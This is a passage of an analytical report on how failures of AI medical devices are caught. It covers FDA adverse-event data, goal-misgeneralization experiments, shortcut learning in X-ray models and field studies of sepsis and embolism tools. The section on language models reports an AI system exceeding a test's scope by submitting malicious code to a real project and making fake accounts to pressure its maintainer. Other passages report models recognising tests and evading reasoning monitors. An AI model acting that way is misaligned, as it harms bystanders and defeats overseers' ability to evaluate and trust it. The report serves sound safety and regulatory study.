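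The system has had ordinary faults of that kind. In September 2023 Acclarent recalled a software version that showed the tip of one cutting instrument in the wrong place. Acclarent warned of fluid leaks and damage to the base of the skull, which are among the injuries in the reports. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change". In July 2024 Integra recalled 265 suction instruments because of incorrect calibration, which could also make the displayed tip position wrong, according to RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024). RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) describes a third recall, in October 2025, of 1,198 adapters that might make the system less accurate than specified when combined with certain versions of another part.

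None of the three notices mentions AI, though a cause as broad as "Software Design Change" doesn't rule it out. Both strokes came before the first recall, and the notices don't link any recalled part to a particular patient. But they show that a wrong position on the screen is poor evidence that the learned component failed, because at least three other things can cause it.

Publicity may distort any later count of reports. The law firm Morgan & Morgan has been seeking TruDi patients as clients in its *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*. Patients who had blamed a complication on bad luck may now report it. Some of those reports may well be correct, but a rise in 2026 would not show that the device had got worse. To find out whether the AI made operations more dangerous, researchers would need the number of operations with and without the AI features, the software version used in each, and the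 injuries that followed. A hospital group that used both versions might have most of this in its records.

### Rare failures or unrecorded ones?

Taken at face value, the reports support managing the safety of the whole device and its use rather than concentrating on the model. Of at least 1,401 reports that Reuters linked to devices on FDA's AI list between 2021 and October 2025, only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. A scanner arm that hits a patient is dangerous whether or not a neural network reads the scan. The home heart monitor seems to have detected what it was built to detect, but people were still misled. The inherited safety management system is well suited to such problems because it makes firms consider the hardware, the users and the intended use together.

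At least 16 adverse event reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors, which use a trained model to filter alerts, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Tuoi Tre News reports that Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. The company attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each incident, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

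The other explanation is that MAUDE contains the failures that fit its rules and forms. One limit is its vocabulary of problem terms. In reports that FDA received from April to August 2026, the second most common term was "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", used 156,996 times, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. That term would fit a pneumonia missed because a model relied on a shortcut, and also a bad reading from an expired glucose strip. None of the 40 most common terms refers to training data, a trained model or a group of patients. In 15,295 cases, the reporter chose a term meaning that no appropriate one was available.

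Some problems are never reported. Babic and colleagues describe a triage tool that doctors ignore because they find it useless. The doctors have no reason to call this a malfunction, and the manufacturer may never learn of it. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) also expected reporting of indirect harms to be particularly low. Their paper, *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, is the protocol for a review of US, British and Australian records. They noted that there was no reporting process specific to AI devices, and that researchers could search the Australian database only for "software", not for AI.

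Even ordinary reporting is incomplete. In *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, Kenner (2026) describes new research on medical devices generally, which found that FDA had let some companies file incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The researchers estimated that at least 12,000 adverse events went uncounted as a result. Lin and colleagues found reports for only 36 of the 691 AI devices they studied. The other 655 may have had no reportable problems, or they may have had problems that nobody reported.

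In the study of 266 reports, the mammography machine had 184 reports in nearly seven years, while computer-assisted detection, software that marks suspicious areas on an image, had one. This difference helps to decide between the explanations. Every detection tool in regular use misses findings, so there must have been far more than one miss in that time. The firms were probably following the rules, because a miss within the accuracy stated in the labelling is not a malfunction. The low number of reports is therefore not evidence that misses are rare or evenly spread across hospitals and patients.

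The reports are good evidence that hardware and use problems occur and sometimes injure people, but very weak evidence that these problems outnumber model failures. A failure that exists only as a pattern across patients will be missed at the fourth step of capture, even if every hospital and manufacturer reports everything the rules require, unless someone has a separate reason to count cases.

### Better reports and regular performance figures

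FDA's main change so far is to the database. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates, and planned for it to replace MAUDE by the end of May. The move appears to have taken longer, since The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE in mid-July as updated monthly. The new system should publish reports in near real time and let users chart them. But Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the reporting requirements have not changed. Faster publication would help people spot a cluster of broken scanner arms, but it would not reveal a miscalibrated tool, because the reports still describe individual events and don't show how many patients the tool was used on.

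Babic and colleagues propose two levels of reform. The first would improve the reports, with stricter checks for missing fields and, ideally, an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. They also want the database to track errors by analysts and technicians. Some of those errors start with how a device presents its answer. A tool might give a patient's risk as log odds of 2, which means a probability of 88%. Few people can do that conversion in their heads, so a doctor could misjudge the risk even though the calculation was right.

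Babic and colleagues' more important suggestion is a regular report that does not depend on an adverse event. Every three months, a manufacturer would tell FDA whether it had significantly updated the training data and whether the conditions of use had changed substantially. It would also report on performance, including differences between groups of patients, and compare pairs of similar patients to look for instability. They would like FDA to recommend benchmarks in draft guidance and ask industry for comments.

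Performance figures would help with the pneumonia tool only if they were broken down by hospital. Suppose that 20 hospitals of equal size use the tool, and that it finds 92% of cases at 19 of them and 60% at the other. The average is 90.4%, so a pooled report would show the tool meeting its 90% requirement. Separate figures would reveal the problem within a quarter if that hospital had at least 20 confirmed cases, by the same calculation used earlier for the 20 unstamped images.

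The hospital would also need to confirm the cases by following up patients whom the tool had cleared and sending the results to the manufacturer, because the tool's output cannot show which pneumonias it missed. This follow-up costs money, and the present reporting rules do not require the hospital to do it. The duty to report changed conditions has a similar weakness, since a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about. Babic and colleagues accept this and recommend that firms monitor their devices to find changes quickly.

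The second level of reform would rely less on a database of events. Babic and colleagues support a proposal for labels, like those on food, that describe the people whose data a firm used to train and test its tool. If a label lists the test patients as white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a clinic in California that treats young Black women has reason to be careful. The US health department has already adopted a similar rule for prediction tools in certified health record software. A label can help a clinic anticipate distribution shift but not detect it, so Babic and colleagues would combine labels with regular reporting by manufacturers and training for doctors.

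All of this would give FDA more to read when it has fewer specialists. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's imaging and software unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A health department spokesperson said FDA was still recruiting people with AI expertise. Quarterly figures from more than 1,300 authorized AI devices would add up to over 5,000 reports a year. That is a small fraction of the total for all devices, but a reviewer would need some statistical skill to notice that one hospital in 20 had dropped to 60%.

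## Experiments on systems that learn the wrong goal

An adverse event report rarely shows why a learned system failed. Researchers have a much better chance of finding out in a laboratory, where they set the training conditions and can change them one at a time. They have used laboratory experiments to study goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The results bear mainly on two steps of capture, preventing a failure and finding it before release. They show that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct objective and still pass a conventional test, but they do not show how often this happens in medical devices.

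### The coin experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents perform on levels they were not trained on. A program generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they want. The agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin.

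*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) used the game for one of the first experimental demonstrations of the failure. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen and earned 10 points for a coin. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

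The objective was correct, because the agent earned points only for reaching the coin. But the coin was at the end of every training level, so going to the end earned the same points as going to the coin. The levels varied widely in layout and difficulty, which taught the agent to handle new obstacles, but nothing in training taught it to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level.

A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with a randomly placed coin, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. An agent heading for the end of a level often bumps into the coin on the way without seeking it. The study suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava better.

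When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more variation helped further. A similar experiment with a mouse in a maze was less encouraging. The researchers trained the mouse with cheese in the top right corner, then varied the cheese's position within larger and larger regions around that corner. The mouse continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

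They also tried to find out what the coin agent had learned to do instead. It might have been heading for the wall or moving right, and ordinary levels could not show which. So they built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. It ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to move right.

The agent's network had a second output, called the critic, which estimated how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An engineer who had studied the critic to find the agent's goal would therefore have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall. Evidence from inside a network can point to the wrong cause when engineers trace a failure, which is the fifth step of capture.

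### An exact definition

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent trained on a reward *R* earns little of *R* in new conditions, but acts as though it were optimizing a different reward, *R′*. To make "acts as though" precise, they compare the probability of the agent's path τ under two assumptions. The probability is *p*agt(τ) if the agent was pursuing some reward, and *p*dev(τ) if it was following a fixed rule with no goal. The definition requires low reward and, on average, *p*agt(τ) > *p*dev(τ).

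They checked the formula on a small grid with scripted paths. For a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, the negative logarithms of the two probabilities were 14.1 and 30, so the goal-directed explanation was about eight million (*e*^15.9) times as likely. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the calculated probability of a goal was only 7%. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the researchers relied on observing the coin agent's behavior.

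*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a wider definition that does not depend on rewards. In the new conditions, the system must be capable of the intended task, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead of the intended one. A system counts as capable if engineers could tune it to do the task well faster than they could train a new one. The "goal" is a description of behaviour, and the system need not represent it internally or want anything.

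One of their examples is an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world. It earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it did not know at the start. In training, it was often accompanied by a scripted bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then substituted a bot that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly, even though its inputs included its recent rewards. Unlike most known examples, this one came from an environment that was not designed to produce the failure.

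In another example, the researchers showed Gopher, a large language model, ten worked sums such as *x* + *y* − 3, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask for. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. When a sum had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had learned the goal of asking at least one question first.

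The coin game can also illustrate how goal misgeneralization differs from other failures.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Coding fault | A programmer swaps the commands for left and right | Correct the line |
| Loss of competence | The agent gets stuck when someone turns the picture upside down | Train it on more kinds of picture |
| Badly chosen objective | The designer awards points for reaching the end, assuming that the coin is there | Change what earns points |
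| Shortcut in a classifier | A program that sorts screenshots into "coin" and "no coin" relies on the end wall | Add screenshots of coins without walls, and walls without coins |
| Goal misgeneralization | The designer awards points for the coin, but the agent runs to the end | Train it on levels where the coin is elsewhere |

A badly chosen objective and goal misgeneralization can produce identical behaviour, but they can be distinguished by the agent's score on its training objective. An agent with a bad objective keeps scoring well on it while its designer is unhappy with the result, whereas the coin agent scores badly on the objective it was trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can also have both problems, if its designers choose a poor objective and it then generalizes badly from that.

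The difference between losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal matters for safety because an improvement that usually makes a system safer could make one with the wrong goal more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans ahead. Better predictions of what its actions will do should make it less likely to blunder, but if it has the wrong goal, they also help it reach that goal.

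The X-ray tool that relied on a scanner's stamp is best described as having a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues think it is difficult to separate goals from capabilities in systems that only classify. Shah and colleagues, however, interpret published shortcuts in pneumonia and skin lesion classifiers as goal misgeneralization. On their reading, the pneumonia classifier's goal was to identify the hospital. The imaginary X-ray tool does not fit that pattern well. If its goal were to find stamps, it would find no pneumonia at the second hospital, where the X-rays have no stamps. It finds 60% of cases there, so it must also be using other evidence.

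The label makes little difference to how a manufacturer prevents the failure. In both cases, the intended feature and another feature appeared together in the training data, so the manufacturer needs data in which they appear separately.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

The coin agent had learned one of at least two goals that fitted its training equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in more practical systems. It calls a training process underspecified if the process can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training.

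Researchers trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting numbers. They then ran stress tests of behaviour that an ordinary held-out test does not cover. Models with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently on the stress tests. The researchers found evidence of this in every application they examined, including medical imaging and predictions from electronic health records.

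The three kinds of stress test they used are easy to apply to the X-ray tool. A stratified test compares results across subgroups, such as images with and without a stamp. A shifted test uses data that differs in a particular way, such as images from a second hospital. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input, for example by covering the stamp, and checks whether the answer changes when it should not.

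Suppose the firm removes the stamps from its training images and trains five copies of the tool with different seeds. All five find 92% of cases at the home hospital. At the second hospital they find 60%, 68%, 75%, 83% and 90%, because each copy relies on different incidental features. The firm cannot tell the best copy from the worst by testing at the home hospital. Test results for one copy also cannot be assumed to hold for another copy trained by the same procedure.

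D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural problem, in which a misleading feature improves the score on the original kind of data. Their example is ink that doctors draw around skin lesions they already suspect. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, so a model that ignores them will do worse on such images.

The stamp is probably a structural problem too, since it marks sicker patients and helps the tool find cases it would otherwise miss. If the firm left the stamps in, all five copies would probably rely on them. One remedy Shah and colleagues discuss is to keep several models that fit the training data and refer a case to a person when the models disagree. This could expose faults that vary between the five copies, but not reliance on the stamp if all five missed the same patients.

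### The coin agent in a compliant quality process

If a firm developed the coin agent under IEC 62304, the software standard, and required it to collect the coin in at least 90% of levels, the firm's records might look like this.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The agent collects the coin in at least 90% of levels |
| Risk file | The agent may miss a coin |
| Code review | The program awards 10 points for the coin and none for anything else |
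| Trace | The requirement leads to the network, and from there to a system test |
| System test | The agent collected 960 coins in 1,000 levels that it had not seen in training |
| Configuration record | Network version, training levels, settings and random seed |
| Known anomalies | None |

Every entry is accurate, and an auditor could rerun the test and get the same result. The firm could extend the test to ten million levels without learning anything new, because the same program generates them all and always puts the coin at the end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that if training does not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the different one in new conditions. The result establishes that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

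A test that put the coin somewhere else could have caught the fault, because it would have separated the two goals. The test need not be large. If passing means collecting at least 18 of 20 coins, an agent that gets 59% of such coins would pass only about once in 350 attempts.

The firm would have to report that test separately, though, because the same small share of unusual levels that helps a lot in training can have little effect on a test's average score. If 10% of the levels in the main test had a coin in a random place, the agent would collect about 96% of the coins in the ordinary levels and 59% in the others. Its overall score would be 92%, and it would pass. It would keep passing until the share of levels with moved coins reached about 16%.

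IEC 62304 might have led the firm to the right test. It calls for inputs at the edges of the permitted range where applicable, so a requirement that stated the range of coin positions would have prompted a tester to try the extremes. But people seldom specify a range for something that has never varied. Shah and colleagues note that training always has many such fixed features, most of which nobody thinks about. Even the length of a test can be such a feature. They trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which it needed shields because monsters were nearly always present. A test of the same length would have shown nothing wrong, but in games of 200 steps the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then went on collecting shields at the expense of the apples that earned it points.

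The firm could partly automate the search. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that it helps to choose training levels where the agent scores far below the best possible score. This method tends to pick levels where pursuing the wrong goal lowers the score. But it can choose only from the levels it is given, and if the generator always puts the coin at the end, none of them would help.

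If a customer later complained and the firm identified the cause, effective corrective action would be simple. The firm could retrain the agent with the coin in varied places and keep the separate test for future versions.

### Language models and agents

Goal misgeneralization is harder to identify in language models because outsiders often do not know exactly what their training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model may have learned to be informative in all circumstances because few of its training questions were harmful. But OpenAI told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like that one. In that case, the model generalized correctly from a flawed objective.

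Recent work has extended the concern to agents, which take many actions to complete a task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that training on feedback may reward work for appearing correct. Over a long task, a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many actions before anyone notices it. One proposed safeguard is to train a second model to judge each step of the agent's reasoning. The review finds that the evidence for this safeguard comes mainly from mathematics, where a judge can check each step individually. That evidence does not show that the method would detect an agent whose steps are all sensible but whose objective is wrong.

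*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralization to the surprising finding that a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A firm that fine-tunes a general model to summarise radiology reports would therefore have reason to retest behaviour unrelated to radiology.

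A serious incident in July 2026 shows how difficult diagnosis can be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. No real-world harm resulted.

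This looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal, since the model was supposed to get the data without attacking bystanders. But it may not be goal misgeneralization, because if training had rewarded success at such tasks regardless of method, the fault would lie in the objective. Alternatively, the model may have mistaken real people for part of the exercise, which raises a problem for testing in general.

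### Systems that can recognise a test

Every product test relies on the product behaving in the test as it will in use. An infusion pump cannot distinguish a test bench from a ward. The X-ray tool receives an image and returns a score, which is the same wherever the image comes from. A large language model receives far more context and may infer from it that it is being tested.

This was already common in 2025. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays findings from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to these findings, Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written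 reasoning. The two models had similar results on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but this is less reassuring if the newer model is more likely to know that it is being tested.

OpenAI accepts part of this point. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the earlier model, cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advises readers to consider the results alongside the evidence that the model recognises tests.

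Models differ widely in how often they mention being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI, found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast, a trade publication. Forkast reports a rate of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate could mean that it recognises fewer tests, or that it recognises as many but mentions them less often.

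A model does not necessarily behave better when it recognises a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

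Good behaviour is open to doubt for a similar reason. Newer models did better in these tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained or more aware of the test, and the test results alone would look the same in either case.

More realistic tests can help. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI risks* describes a method that recreates the conditions of ordinary use. GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's existing tests as tests 99.72% of the time, but the new ones only 5.12% of the time, close to the 5.38% rate at which it mistook real use for a test. A firm building a medical product on a language model could likewise test it on ordinary hospital records, with their abbreviations and irrelevant notes, instead of tidy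 examination questions. This would make the test harder to recognise, though it would not prove that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

### From games to medical devices

The experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but their failure rates cannot be applied to medical devices. Researchers designed most of the environments to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their examples therefore reveal little about how likely the failure is in practice.

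Many medical devices also have a much narrower task than the agents in these experiments. An image analyser gives one answer per image, and a doctor often checks that answer, so the analyser has little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal over hundreds of actions. A closer counterpart would be a device that acts repeatedly on its own, such as a hypothetical insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning to keep blood glucose within a safe range. If everyone in its training data ate lunch at noon, it might learn to give insulin at noon instead of responding to a meal. A patient who skipped lunch would then receive a precisely delivered dose at a dangerous time. If the controller had instead lost its competence altogether, it might behave oddly enough for someone to notice.

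Games may also make the remedy look easier than it is. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin in thousands of levels by changing a setting. A firm may need images of real patients from other hospitals, each with a reliable diagnosis, to separate pneumonia from a scanner's stamp. It can cover a stamp digitally, but not every difference between two groups of patients can be removed that way.

None of the studies of recalls or adverse event reports discussed earlier identifies a cleared device that failed through goal misgeneralization. The medical examples from Shah and colleagues come from published research on classifiers and count as goal misgeneralization only under the wider definition. The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because this cause would not normally appear in recall records or event reports. To identify a case, an investigator would need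 to know what the training rewarded, show that the device had kept its skill, and run a test in which the intended goal and the suspected one required different actions.

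## Field studies of clinical models in use

Laboratory experiments don't show how clinical models perform on real patients. Researchers can measure this by comparing a model's answers with hospital records, which include the patients it wrongly cleared. These field studies are the best evidence on the fourth step of capture, noticing a failure in use, because they count misses that nobody reported. They provide weaker evidence about causes, since outsiders can rarely examine a commercial model closely.

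### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The clearest evidence on causes comes from research models, which researchers can retrain and probe freely. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

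Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, so a model could score well on the combined images just by recognising which hospital an image came from.

A model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ordered images from the same hospital at random, would reach an AUC of about 0.86 without using any information about the lungs. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. If we pair a random pneumonia image with a random image without pneumonia, the hospital alone ranks the pneumonia image higher in about 73% of pairs. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and random ordering gets half of those right.

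Zech and colleagues showed that a network could recognise which hospital an image came from in more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so removing the tokens would not have solved the problem.

The researchers then built training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied.

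| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the shortcut became more useful, the network did better on the ordinary test and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap in the last two rows is too large to be due to chance.

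Training and testing at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. A network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department every time. The two used different makes of scanner, and the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

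*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes an extreme version of the same fault. Developers of COVID-19 models had often taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Networks trained this way lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. In one test, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one.

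DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at a second hospital, the obvious remedy, can miss shortcuts that work there too. The chest drains described earlier are an example, because they accompany collapsed lungs at any hospital.

Better data can prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that one public collection of COVID-19 X-rays contained shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals did not. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models a year into the pandemic, and gives shortcut learning as a major reason. This evidence does not show that shortcuts reached patients.

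### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. FDA did not regulate the model as a device when researchers studied it, so its history is evidence about the scope of the rules rather than how well the quality system works.

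*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Random alerts at the same rate would have missed 82%. About one in eight hospitalizations with an alert involved sepsis.

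Researcher Karandeep Singh explained the discrepancy in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by IHPI, a University of Michigan research institute. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. It also used antibiotics as an input, so some alerts may have come when doctors already suspected sepsis.

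This was a badly chosen training target, and the model could meet it without being very useful. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. In the standards' terms, the model might have passed verification against Epic's definition but failed validation against what hospitals needed.

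Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences in performance beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group.

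Results still varied widely between hospitals. Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 out of 100 to catch 60% of the sepsis cases studied, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score that early. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of the total.

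Results also depend on how predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each score counts separately. Counting each score is closer to what a nurse would experience, and it gave about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Wong, Currey and colleagues report that more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released the replacement.

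### Cost in place of need

Health systems use prediction models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such model, a widely used commercial product, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the model's inputs and what it had been trained to predict.

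The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that predicted costs accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

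An ordinary accuracy test would not have found the fault, because the model worked as its developers had specified. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed even a conventional check of whether cost was a valid measure. The developers could have foreseen the problem only by asking whether cost meant the same thing for every group.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. They made many of the final decisions about who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients at each score whom a model trained on chronic illness predicted to be sickest would have raised it to 26.9%. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on a doctor's review as a safeguard, although judging a stranger's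 future needs is harder than checking an X-ray.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The correction was fairly simple once the cause was known. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

### Cleared devices in hospitals

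Recent studies of cleared devices are better evidence about the quality system, because the devices' makers had to follow it. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) tested two Aidoc tools that detect pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. One reads scans ordered for a suspected clot, and the other looks for unexpected clots on scans ordered for other reasons. The study used two years of scans from a health system with 17 facilities.

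| Tool | Scans | Share of clots found before clearance | Share found in hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected clots | 30,678 | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Unexpected clots | 37,191 | 89.7% | 73.5% |

The tool for suspected clots missed about 430 of the 3,279 clots. It would have missed about 170 if it had matched its earlier sensitivity.

The gap does not prove that the models got worse. Both tools also raised fewer false alarms than in their clearance tests, as they would if someone had set a stricter threshold. Mansuri and colleagues could not confirm that the hospitals used the version FDA had cleared.

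The clearance test may also have contained easier cases. In the hospitals, the tool found 99.3% of saddle clots, which straddle the main artery's fork, 91.2% of clots in the main and lobar arteries, and only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches classified. Even if the clearance test had included no clots in smaller arteries, 46% of its clots would have had to be saddle clots to produce a figure of 94.9%, compared with 4.5% in the hospitals. Location alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the clearance test had only 499 scans, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was 91.0%, so easier cases and luck together could explain it. The public summary does not give the clots' locations, so outsiders cannot check whether its cases were easier.

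The tool also found 89.7% of recent clots but 65.3% of older ones, and 95.2% of cases affecting both lungs but 70.5% of those affecting only the left. The researchers suggest the training data may have contained too few left-sided cases. Among patients aged 40 to 65, the tool found 77.1% of cases in outpatients and 86.3% in emergency patients. Differences by race were smaller, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The tool found 88.5% of cases in White patients, 85.9% in Black patients and 83.6% in Hispanic patients.

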